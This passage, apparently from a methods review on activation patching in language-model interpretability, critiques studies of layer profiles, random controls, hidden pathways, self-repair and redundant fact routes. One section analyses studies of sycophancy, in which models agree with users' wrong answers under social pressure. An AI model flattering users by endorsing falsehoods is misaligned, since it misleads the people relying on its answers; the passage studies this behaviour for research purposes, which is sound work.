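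In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions, then patched the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time. Average recovery of the correct answer's logit was about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and small and very variable in Mistral 7B. The profile for StableLM-2 1.6B looked wrong, because recovery was about 1.0 at every depth, including the first layer, and reached 1.38 on one group of questions.

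Marín attributes this to the way the software stores StableLM's layers. The saved states were misaligned with the layers receiving them, so every patch inserted a state from near the end of the network. Marín has not yet rerun the experiment with corrected code to confirm this. The paper excludes StableLM and concludes from the other two models that patching doesn't locate the effect in any single layer.

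That conclusion may be backwards. The two prompts differ only in their last token, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at every earlier position is identical in both runs. Patching the last position after any layer therefore replaces everything that differs between the runs, and recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer of every model. By this standard, StableLM's average is close to correct, although its results vary far too much between questions, and the near-zero results are the furthest off. This argument assumes one-token answers, as the method describes. Some of the paper's sample answers are whole sentences, and the expected recovery for those would be harder to work out.

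Marín also describes a fault that gave no error message. The library's code for collecting activations interfered with the patching code, and the model sometimes returned "not a number" values. Some averaging functions skip these values, so counting them helps. Marín fixed the fault by turning off the library's collection during patched runs and removing each patch as soon as its run ended. Rerunning an unpatched prompt at the end of the experiment is a quick check that no patch remains.

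### A ceiling and a floor for recovery

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied problems that a model solved when the text was clean but failed when it contained typos or similar errors. They patched clean activations into the failing runs and counted how many answers became correct. They formally required that the full patch, applied to all layers together, repair at least 80% of a model's failures.

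| Model | Failures repaired by the full patch | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | No |
| Mistral-7B | At most 65% | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | No |

Labiosa and colleagues treat a low figure as a sign that patching is unreliable on that model. The figure would be 100% for any model if the prompts were of equal length and the score used only the next token, so a shortfall reflects the set-up more than the model. Typos often change the number of tokens, which makes positions hard to match, and many of the answers were long enough for later tokens to undo the repair.

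The gate affected the paper's conclusions. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the layers whose activations changed most under typos tended to be those where patching helped least, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Gemma's correlation was +0.39, but it had failed the gate, so the researchers didn't count it as a counterexample. Researchers need to set such a threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise they could use it to discard exceptions.

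Qwen2.5-14B passed the gate, but a random patch also repaired 20.5% of its failures. One likely reason is that the experiment included only prompts the model had failed. Any disturbance will push some borderline answers back to being correct, and there were no correct answers for it to spoil. Recovery can be rescaled to allow for both limits:

adjusted recovery = (patch − random patch) / (full patch − random patch)

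The early, middle and late thirds of Qwen2.5-14B's layers repaired 73.1%, 71.1% and 42.3% of failures. After adjustment, the values are 0.82, 0.78 and 0.34. The order is the same, but the late layers' effect drops from about 58% of the early layers' effect to about 41%.

### Whether the content of the patch matters

To build a random control, draw a random direction r and add it to the corrupted activation at the same length as the real change:

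h_random = h_corrupted + ‖h_clean − h_corrupted‖ · r/‖r‖

Adding a random change of the same length as the real patch's change tests whether a disturbance of that size is enough to produce the effect. The length has to be recalculated for each layer, because the clean and corrupted activations may be much further apart in late layers than in early ones. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, for instance, a random change worked as well as the real patch at the last layer.

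Passing this control is weaker evidence than failing it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a random vector barely moves the activation along the few directions that later layers may depend on. An unrelated donor is a harder test because its activation is one the model produces.

Several unrelated donor prompts are better than one, because a single donor can give an unrepresentative result. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of an attention sublayer with its value from 15 other prompts. On average this removed the sublayer's contribution, but the effect varied widely from donor to donor.

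The result to expect from an unrelated donor also depends on the measure. Suppose the donor is "Water is made of hydrogen and", and we patch its last-token state into the Colosseum run after the final layer. The model will predict "oxygen". KL recovery will probably be far below 0, but if the model has no preference between "Paris" and "Rome", the logit difference will be 0. In the four-token example, that counts as a recovery of 0.59. An unrelated donor can therefore score well on logit difference without containing anything about Paris, so we should plot its whole profile next to the real one.

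A same-label donor for the Colosseum run could be "The Trevi Fountain is in". Patching from it should leave "Rome" as the answer. If the model starts to favour "Paris", the patch is doing something other than transferring the landmark. The researcher can also use a donor that shares the clean run's answer, such as "The Louvre is in". If patching from the Eiffel Tower prompt restores "Paris" but patching from the Louvre prompt doesn't, the effect may depend on a detail specific to the Eiffel Tower prompt.

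Held-out prompts guard against choosing a layer because of noise. Suppose a model has 36 layers, none with a real effect, and each layer's estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. The highest of the 36 estimates will still average about 0.11. Choosing the layer on half of the prompts and measuring its effect on the other half removes this bias. Testing on other models is a harder check. In three models, Labiosa and colleagues found two statistics of the weights and gradients that correlated with where fine-tuning helped most, but these statistics failed to predict the best layers in two other models.

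### States the model never reaches

A patch can work as intended and still put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Suppose the states that ordinary prompts produce fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how often three methods produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. They added the average difference between two conditions, reconstructed activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapped part of an activation along learned directions. With each method, the resulting activations were further from natural ones than sets of natural activations were from each other. They didn't test swapping whole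 activations, so their results don't show how much this affects an ordinary layer profile.

They also built a small network in which such a patch gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. It has four inputs and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the sum of its units is positive, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this difference to a B state.

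| State | h | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A. But for the first B state, the change comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the patch had triggered the network's normal way of recognising A. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. They extend the example to show that a patch can also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

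Replacing a B state with a complete A state avoids the problem here, because the network then computes exactly what it computes for A. The problem remains if the donor is the average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), because all three units are zero for that average and the network classifies it as B.

An unnatural patched activation is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in directions that later layers don't use, because the difference doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A patch that works through a hidden pathway may be adequate evidence that the output can change, but it is poor evidence of how the model normally produces that output.

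One way to look for unnatural states is to measure how far a patched activation is from a large set of ordinary ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, includes such a check in a software library for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary activations. This counts a deviation as large if the activations rarely vary in that direction. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, estimating Σ directly takes more than 4,096 examples, so with fewer the researcher has to reduce the dimensions or regularise the estimate. Nadaf's library labels a patch as harmful if it is both far from ordinary data and has a large effect. A correct patch can also have a large effect, so the label is a reason to investigate and not proof of a hidden pathway.

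Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point among the natural ones and checking whether the effect survives. In their example, the effect disappears for the first B state, as it should. It also disappears for the second, where it should have survived because the patch worked through u₁, which a natural A state also uses. Both effects disappear because the nearest point is the average A state, which the network doesn't classify as A. They also suggest checking which units become active, and this separates the two cases correctly.

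A whole activation from an ordinary prompt will usually pass a distance check because the model produced it, but its combination with the other tokens may be unnatural. The check is therefore more useful when applied to the states that the patched run computes in later layers. Variengien and Winsor made a check of this kind when they compared patched runs with ordinary prompts that combined the same story and question.

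### Patching part of an activation

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way partial patches can mislead. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 4 along the disconnected direction, but no later layer uses it. The two runs have the same value along the dormant direction, but changing that value would change the answer.

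The two runs differ by 4/√2 along the diagonal between the disconnected and dormant directions. Patching only along this diagonal therefore moves the activation by 2 in each of the original directions. Only the movement along the dormant direction changes the answer. The diagonal seems to carry the signal, although the dormant direction was the same in both runs and the disconnected one has no effect. Patching the whole activation would move it by 4 along the disconnected direction and by 0 along the dormant one, so the answer would stay the same.

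Makelov and colleagues found this in practice on the indirect-object task. They trained a single direction in an MLP's hidden activations to best change the answer. The resulting direction seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. MLPs are especially prone to this problem because their hidden activations usually have several times as many dimensions as their outputs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden dimensions and 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output.

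It is debatable whether the result is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes two directions that both carry the signal but cancel each other in ordinary runs, in which case the patch would reveal a real part of the computation by disturbing the balance. They think it unlikely that so many MLPs would contain such pairs. They also consider patches to parts of the residual stream less prone to the problem, and they found a direction there and confirmed its role with further experiments. A profile that patches whole activations avoids this particular problem because it doesn't select a direction.

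### When later layers compensate

A profile can also miss an important layer because other layers compensate for the change. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one sublayer's output at a time and measured how much each later sublayer added directly to the logit of the model's original answer.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the attention output in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed more. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues call the takeover by later attention the Hydra effect, and researchers also call it self-repair. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a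 technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

Suppose a sublayer adds 2 to the right answer's logit. If noising removes this contribution and later layers restore 1.4, the logit falls by only 0.6, which is 0.3 of the full effect. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the remaining effect is usually still large enough to see. But KL is roughly proportional to the square of a small logit change, so the effect measured with KL falls to about 0.09 of its full size. A sublayer that is easy to see in a noising profile using logit difference can therefore be missed in one using KL.

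To check for self-repair, a researcher can compare the later sublayers' direct contributions with and without the patch, as McGrath and colleagues did, or hold the later sublayers at their clean values while noising the earlier one. In the second case, the full 2 logits should disappear. Nadaf compared direct contributions with patching effects in two reward models and found average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03, so neither ranking could replace the other. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways may explain the disagreement.

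Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nobody has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to write a vector partly opposite to the preceding layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

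Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled one layer's contribution before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could make the next layer write in a similar direction instead, most often early in the network. If a researcher patches a clean MLP output into layer 10 of a corrupted run, layer 11 may therefore cancel part of it, and the effect on the output would understate layer 10's contribution. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, which much of the early patching work used, so sublayer profiles for GPT-2 may not show how strongly neighbouring layers interact in newer models.

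Overwriting the whole residual stream at a position limits compensation, because the patch replaces the contributions of all earlier layers at once. But later layers can still bring the old signal back from other tokens, as happened with the marker tokens in *Deneb-Vritra*.

### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* suggests how common alternative routes might be. Using 2,000 prompts per model, the study first copied the state at the subject's name, such as "Angela Merkel", from one layer into all later layers, so that those layers could not develop it further. The earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly marked the end of the main route.

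The researchers then ran their search twice for an alternative working set of layers, first up to that point and then to the end of the model.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average end of the main route | Layer 4.6 | Layer 8.0 |
| Average length of the main route, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
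| Average end of the alternative route | Layer 13.9 | Layer 18.1 |
| Average length of the alternative route, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For about a third of the facts, combining the start of one route with the end of the other also still gave the right answer. The search always took the longest jump available, so it probably missed some routes.

The depth of a route depends on how the researchers corrupt the skipped layers. When they filled those layers with an earlier state of the same name instead of a state from another person's name, the alternative routes were about as long but ended at layers 17.7 and 20.9 on average.

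The redundancy is between layers, not positions. Replacing the name's state with another person's in all the layers after the main route made the model lose the answer in over 99% of cases. Patching the residual stream at the name over many layers can therefore show that the name matters, even if noising any one layer's output changes nothing.

If the MLPs in layers 4 and 12 can each supply a fact, they form an OR gate, and a single-layer noising profile is flat. Noising both removes the answer. If E is the effect of a patch, the interaction between components A and B is

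I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

Here the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. An interaction of zero means the two effects add up. This calculation needs a measure such as logit difference. With KL, two small, equal and independent effects in the same direction would seem to interact, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so both together would give about four times the KL of one alone.

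Testing every joint patch takes a lot of compute, since a 48-layer model has 1,128 pairs of layers and 17,296 groups of three. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching components one at a time while exploring, and using joint patches to confirm a hypothesis. The researcher can noise the proposed group together, which should remove the behaviour, and separately noise everything outside it, which should preserve the behaviour. Joint patches also change more of the model's state than single patches do, so the researcher needs to run the same test on random groups of equal size to show that the choice of layers matters.

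### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The self-patch changes the output | Misaligned layers or positions, or runs with different arithmetic | Compare the layer indices, and use the same cache setting and precision in both runs |
| The full patch recovers much less than 1 | The patch isn't taking effect, the prompts have different lengths, or the score covers later tokens | Confirm that the activation changed, count the tokens, and score only the next token |
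| Recovery is near 1 at every layer | The patch covers every position that differs, or the saved layers are out of step | List the patched positions and run a self-patch at each layer |
| Recovery is near 0 at every layer | The patch isn't taking effect, or the signal travels through other tokens | Run a full patch, then patch other positions |
| A random vector or unrelated donor works as well as the real one | The measure rewards any disturbance | Subtract the control and report both answers' log-probabilities |
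| The peak disappears on new prompts | The researcher chose the highest of many noisy values | Choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another |
| Part of an activation has an effect but the whole does not | A dormant direction, or two directions that normally cancel | Patch the component directions separately |
| A patch with a large effect produces unusual later states | A hidden pathway | Compare active units and later states with those of ordinary runs |
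| A sublayer contributes strongly, but noising it changes little | Self-repair or an alternative route | Hold later sublayers fixed, then noise several components together |

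## What published studies found with KL and Jensen-Shannon profiles

Two studies patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the layers where pressure to choose a wrong answer changes its output. One patched layer 32, where the effect seemed largest, and the other located the change at layers 14 to 18. The difference is probably mostly due to how the researchers chose the layer. Similar choices affect the results for personalisation, gendered phrasing, ambiguous words and step-by-step reasoning.

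### Sycophancy at the last layer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied it with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Before each question, they added a sentence that named a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models of similar size agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The rate hardly changed when the user also claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

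They then looked for the layer responsible in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first step was observational. They applied the logit lens to each layer, with and without the opinion in the prompt, and computed the KL divergence between the two distributions. It stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply towards the end. They called the layer with the highest divergence the critical layer, which was 32 in Llama and 27 in Qwen. (They also describe Llama's curve as peaking around layer 23, which may refer to the start of the steep rise.)

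The second step was a causal test, but only of the critical layer. Replacing Llama's activation at that layer with the one from the plain prompt reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. Wang and colleagues concluded that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so its critical layer is the last one. The logit lens at that layer gives the model's actual output, so the KL there only measures how much the opinion changed the answer. If the patch covered the last token, where the study applied the lens, it swapped the two runs' answers and would have done so regardless of which layers determined them.

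The figures fit this explanation. When users claimed some level of expertise, Llama agreed with 46% to 49% of their wrong opinions, so 47% is about what a complete exchange would give. If the 36% is in percentage points, the other patch left sycophancy at around 11%. A model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly would choose the user's wrong option about 11% of the time by chance. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so layer 27 is its last or second-to-last, depending on whether the count starts at 0.

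The patch therefore shows that the last layer contains the answer, which is true for every behaviour. It isn't evidence that deep layers override knowledge stored in the model.

### One change or two stages

Wang and colleagues also argue that sycophancy develops in two stages. Besides KL, they computed a decision score for each option x from the logit-lens scores of the four answer letters:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

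A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In Llama, the scores with the opinion separated from those without it at layers 16 to 19, several layers before the KL divergence rose. The researchers interpret this as a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in representation.

A single preference that grows steadily could produce the same delay, because the decision score depends only on which letter is ahead, while KL also depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the lens gives A a logit of 0.1 without the opinion, and B a logit of 0.1 with it, while the other letters have 0. The decision score of A is 1 without the opinion and 0 with it, the largest possible difference, but the KL between the two distributions over the four letters is only 0.003. If a later layer raises both logits from 0.1 to 5, the decision scores stay the same and the KL rises to 4.9.

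The paper's explanation for the small effect of expertise is that the models don't encode it. At layer 32, the last layer, the average states for beginner, intermediate and advanced users pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to nearly 1. But similar averages there don't rule out a small difference that a probe could detect, or a clearer one at earlier layers or tokens. A model could also encode expertise and not use it for this task.

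### Pressure from other models at layers 14 to 18

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) patched a range of layers in the same Llama model, using 400 MMLU humanities questions on which the model had given the right answer a probability above 0.8. The pressured prompt added arguments from three other language models for the same wrong option, and a closing statement that all three agreed. Both prompts ended with "The correct answer is (" so that the next token would be a letter.

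They patched the clean state into the pressured run at the last token and measured the probability of the right answer. This is a single-token measure, not a divergence. The pressure had lowered the probability by 0.764 on average, and patching restored this much of it:

| Layer patched | Probability restored | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | About 0 | About 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
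| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and later | About 0.74 | About 97% |

The same rise appeared on 200 science and mathematics questions, and at the same layers in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which also has 32 layers.

A rise in a last-token profile means that information is arriving from other tokens, and the sublayer patches support this. Restoring only the attention output recovered 0.230 at layer 14 and 0.547 at layer 17, while restoring any single MLP output in the window recovered nothing measurable. Neither sublayer helped at layer 16, so the large effect of the full patch there came mostly from what earlier layers had added. These results support the claim that the window has a causal role and suggest that attention in layers 14 and 17 produces much of the effect. They don't show where the model weighs the other models' arguments against its stored knowledge, because that could happen at earlier,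 unpatched tokens.

Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast their result with the late-layer shift that Wang and colleagues reported for a single user's opinion, but the two kinds of pressure may act at similar depths. Wang and colleagues' decision scores separated at layers 16 to 19. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested a single user's aggressive assertion on 50 science and mathematics questions, and patching restored most of the effect within layers 14 to 18. Wang and colleagues patched only one layer, and would probably have found a similar rise if they had patched every layer.

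There is some evidence that the type of pressure matters. Kumarappan and Mujoo also used a logit lens restricted to the four answer letters, and recorded the first layer at which the wrong letter led by more than 0.03 for at least three consecutive layers. That layer was 17 for the three models' arguments and 16 for a single user's assertion on science and mathematics questions, but 27 for the same assertion on humanities questions. The assertion was less persuasive on humanities questions, so the wrong letter may have needed more layers to take the lead on average even if the information arrived at the same depth. A patching profile for those questions would help show whether it did arrive at the same depth.

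### Is the window specific to pressure?

The window at layers 14 to 18 might have little to do with sycophancy. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained probes to read the correct letter from the last token of clean prompts, without the phrase that introduces the answer. Accuracy rose from 40.8% at layer 14 to 79.5% at layer 19, compared with 25% for guessing. So even without pressure, the answer becomes readable at the last token in about the same layers. In studies of arithmetic in Llama models, the numbers also reached the last token at around layers 15 to 18.

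The model may therefore use these layers to move whatever answer it has to the position where it will output that answer. Patching between two clean questions whose correct answers have different letters would test this. If recovery also rises at layers 14 to 18 in that test, the model uses these layers to move answers in general, and the pressure affects which answer it moves.

Their comparison of different forms of pressure fits this idea. They repeated the patching on prompts with arguments from four other models, varying how many of the four argued for the wrong option. When the arguments appeared in the user's message, patching restored a lot only if nearly all four models were wrong, but two or three were enough when the arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier replies. In every condition that produced an effect, the rise began and ended at the same layers and differed only in height.

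Kumarappan and Mujoo also used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 to test how the pressure changes the activations. On 50 questions, they reset the 100 features that had changed most under pressure to their average clean values. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5. Restoring features that the pressure had weakened accounted for most of the fall. They conclude that pressure mainly suppresses features used for ordinary reasoning and doesn't activate a special sycophancy circuit.

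A simpler explanation for the small rise for the right answer is that the right letter differs between questions, so an average over clean questions can't encode it for any particular one. Patching in the average can remove an effect of the pressure that the questions share, but the model still has to get the answer from elsewhere. The single-donor patch near that layer restored almost the whole gap because its clean state came from the same question.

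Many researchers blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences. In the paper, base models, which had not had this training, were at least as susceptible as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. This is good evidence that RLHF isn't the only cause, but the susceptibility rates come from a classifier applied to activations at layer 25, not from the models' answers. The patching profiles also cover only instruction-tuned models, so the location of sycophancy in base models is inferred from the logit lens alone.

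### Ranking layers by recovery

Yan and colleagues studied implicit personalisation, in which a model adapts to hints about who the user is. The hints included cultural references, food and hobbies, and a matched neutral dialogue covered the same topics without the hints. Every dialogue ended by asking for five film recommendations. The study tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on nine conditions covering race, gender and age, with 50 matched dialogues in each. Yan and colleagues patched every layer and scored the results with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays bounded even when a film title is likely in only one of the runs.

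They patched the last token's state, just after each layer's attention sublayer, from the hinted run into the neutral one. Their recovery score was

recovery = 1 − JS(hinted, patched) / (JS(hinted, neutral) + 0.005)

with values below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. The added 0.005 prevents division by very small numbers, but it also raises the floor. If the baseline divergence is 0.005, a patch that does nothing scores 0.5. This affects all layers about equally, so it distorts the height of the profile more than the order of the layers.

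They dropped the 40% of samples with the smallest baseline divergence, which left about 30 per condition. A percentage rule keeps that many even when the hints had no effect. For instance, hints suggesting a white user didn't significantly change the recommendations in any of the five models, and a fixed threshold might have excluded that condition entirely.

They then ranked the layers by average recovery and used the top ten. Of these, 7 to 9 stayed in the top ten under other divergences, whereas two random sets of ten layers out of 32 would share only about three. The choice of divergence therefore matters little for this ranking, but the agreement doesn't show that the chosen layers have a special role. If the patch replaces the residual stream itself, a last-token profile has to reach full recovery at the end of the network, so any reasonable divergence would put many of the last layers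 near the top. Ranking the layers by increment would better show where the hints' effect reaches the last token.

Yan and colleagues also found that the activation difference in the chosen layers predicts how much the recommendations change. Its correlation with the change in film descriptions was between 0.49 and 0.82, depending on the model, when hints suggested a Black user, and at most 0.34 when they suggested a white user. This correlation is useful for detecting personalisation, but one would expect it near the end of the network, where the last token's state largely determines how the reply begins. Comparing it with the correlation at other layers would show whether the location matters.

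### Removing the direction they found

Patching the whole state can't show which part of it matters, so Yan and colleagues followed up by removing a single direction in three of the models. They averaged the difference between hinted and neutral states to get a direction v for race, gender or age. They then changed each activation h at a few of the highest-ranked layers while the model wrote its recommendations:

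h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h that lies along v, while α = 5 replaces that part with one four times as large in the opposite direction. These stronger settings produced the largest effects. The table gives the change in the share of recommended films associated with the targeted attribute, in dialogues that hinted at two attributes.

| Model | Attributes hinted at | Direction targeted | Change at α = 1 | Largest reduction |
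|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | −0.059 | −0.130 (α = 4) |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −0.019 | −0.092 (α = 5) |
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | −0.009 | −0.169 (α = 5) |

Exact removal significantly reduced the targeted share in three of the 18 combinations of model and attributes, and the best setting reduced it in seven. The Mistral result is the largest in the study, but exact removal had almost no effect there. The result therefore shows that pushing hard against the direction changes the recommendations, but not that the model normally depends on that direction.

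The evidence is better for race in Qwen. At α = 1, a random direction that changed the activations by the same amount didn't reduce the share of race-associated films. But the effect wasn't always specific to race. In the dialogues about race and age, the strongest reduction for race also lowered the share of age-associated films by 0.104.

Exact removal may also have left the direction available to later layers. Yan and colleagues changed the input to the normalisation step before the MLP. In common implementations of these models, a change there affects the MLP's input but not the residual stream that bypasses it.

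These tests support claims about a direction more strongly than claims about a layer. In one Mistral test, a control labelled a "layer sham" had almost no effect, which may mean that the same intervention fails at other layers. But a direction estimated at one layer can represent something different at another, so a fairer comparison would estimate a new direction at each layer and remove it there.

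### A high curve without a baseline

Van Koevering and Field interpreted their KL curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as evidence that early layers process gender-associated phrasing, though the curve fell only from about 6.5 in the first layers to 5.4 at layer 22. They measured divergence from the unpatched run, which shows how much patching changed the output but not whether it moved the output towards that of the donor run.

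With 1,034 pairs and standard deviations of 3.4 to 3.7, each mean has a standard error of about 0.11. The decline from layer 0 to layer 22 is therefore probably real. The five highest layers differ from each other by at most 0.18, so ranking them reliably would take a paired comparison.

A KL of 6.5 is very large for two phrasings of one request. If the model were certain of its next token and a patch made all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely, the KL from the unpatched distribution would be about 11.8. The reported value is more than half of that.

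The patch probably covered tokens where the prompts' wording differed, because the KL is highest at layer 0. If the patch had covered only the last token, and both prompts ended the same way, its effect should have started near zero. Where the wording differs, tokens are hard to match. In one of the paper's examples, the version with more women-associated features has 70 words, while the other has 36 and leaves out the request for help writing the email. Some of the KL could therefore come from misaligned tokens or a changed task.

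Three controls would help to separate a transfer of style from damage:

| Control | Expected if the patch transfers style | Expected if it mainly does damage |
|---|---|---|
| KL between the two unpatched outputs | Around 6.5 | Much lower |
| KL between the patched output and the donor's output | Near 0 for early patches | High |
| Patch from a paraphrase in the same style, with a similar difference in length | Much lower than 6.5 | Still around 6.5 |

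The same-style paraphrase is the most informative control because it keeps the misalignment and removes the difference in style. Even if the results of all three controls supported a transfer of style, they wouldn't show that layers 0 to 7 do anything special with it. Showing that would require patching those layers' attention and MLP outputs separately.

Van Koevering and Field also added a direction from their probe to the activations at layer 5. At a moderate strength, this made the model write more hesitantly. Subtracting the direction broke the model's formatting, and higher strengths made it repeat single words. This suggests that the direction affects style, but a test at one layer can't show that the early layers are the best place to find it.

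### Ambiguous words and the final position

Scott and colleagues studied ambiguous words by patching 66 to 86 pairs of sentences with homonyms in each of three models, and 25 to 36 pairs with words whose meaning has drifted, such as "mouse". For homonyms in GPT-2 small, the overlap with the donor's most likely tokens rose from 0.34 in early layers to about 0.97 in late ones.

They describe the patch site as the position of the ambiguous word. Their example sentences, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", are identical up to and including "bank". The models can't use later words, so the state at "bank" is the same in both sentences, and swapping it would change nothing at any layer. The pairs that showed an effect must have had different words before the patched token, or the patch must have covered a later token.

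The overlap of 0.97 in the late layers means that they patched the same position from which they read the output. The almost complete transfer in the last few layers follows from that choice of position.

The middle layers are more informative, but the size of their effect depends on the starting overlap. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose most likely next tokens overlapped by less than 0.4 before patching, so some, and possibly most, of the 0.34 overlap in early layers could have been there already. If so, the 0.78 overlap in the middle layers represents a smaller effect than it seems to. Readers could calculate a proper recovery score if the unpatched overlap were reported.

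The way they selected pairs also affects their logit-lens result, which is that predictions for the two senses differ most in the final layers. For this experiment, they kept only pairs where the KL between the model's next-token predictions exceeded 0.5. The lens matches the model's output at the last layer, so this rule favours pairs with a large final divergence but sets no minimum for earlier layers. The increase towards the final layers could still be real, but choosing pairs by a separate measure of meaning would be a fairer test.

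They then set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time and found that different models were vulnerable at different layers. Zeroing the stream at a layer also deletes what all the earlier layers added, so the result shows how well the model recovers from losing the whole state at that point, not how much that layer contributes.

### Patching from a chain of reasoning

Dura and colleagues patched individual attention heads, so the effect of a patch isn't guaranteed to reach full recovery in the last layer. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and SVAMP, a set of simple math word problems. In the clean run, the prompt included an example with written reasoning, and the model reasoned before answering. In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer.

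The runs with and without written reasoning don't have matching tokens, so the researchers patched each head's output at every token of the reasoning into the position just after "The answer is" in the run without reasoning. They scored each patch by Jensen-Shannon divergence and by their logit margin.

Dura and colleagues found that patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. They therefore grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and chose the most effective heads for each group. Patching all the chosen heads together moved the output towards that of the clean run. Activations from another problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the shift. Setting the chosen heads to zero made the answers less accurate. Dura and colleagues interpret the heads as a distributed set of components that support reasoning.

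The results support a causal claim about the heads as a group, but it is less clear what information the heads carry. The source tokens come from a reasoning trace that eventually contains the answer. If the trace includes "5 + 3 = 8", a late head's output just before "8" may already make "8" more likely. Patching this output into the position where the model is about to answer could supply "8" directly, without transferring any reasoning.

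The patches from other problems help to separate these possibilities. Another problem usually has a different answer, so whatever still transfers is probably something general, such as a tendency to produce a number. The extra effect of patching from the same problem includes any effect of transferring the answer itself. Dura and colleagues could test for this by using only source tokens from before the answer can be read from the trace. If the effect remained, it would be stronger evidence that the heads carry intermediate steps.

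The patch site also biases the ranking toward late heads. A head in the last layer writes directly to the prediction, while an early head's output must pass through many layers that are still processing the prompt without reasoning. Ranking heads by their individual effects can therefore miss early heads that are needed to produce the reasoning.

### Behaviour or method

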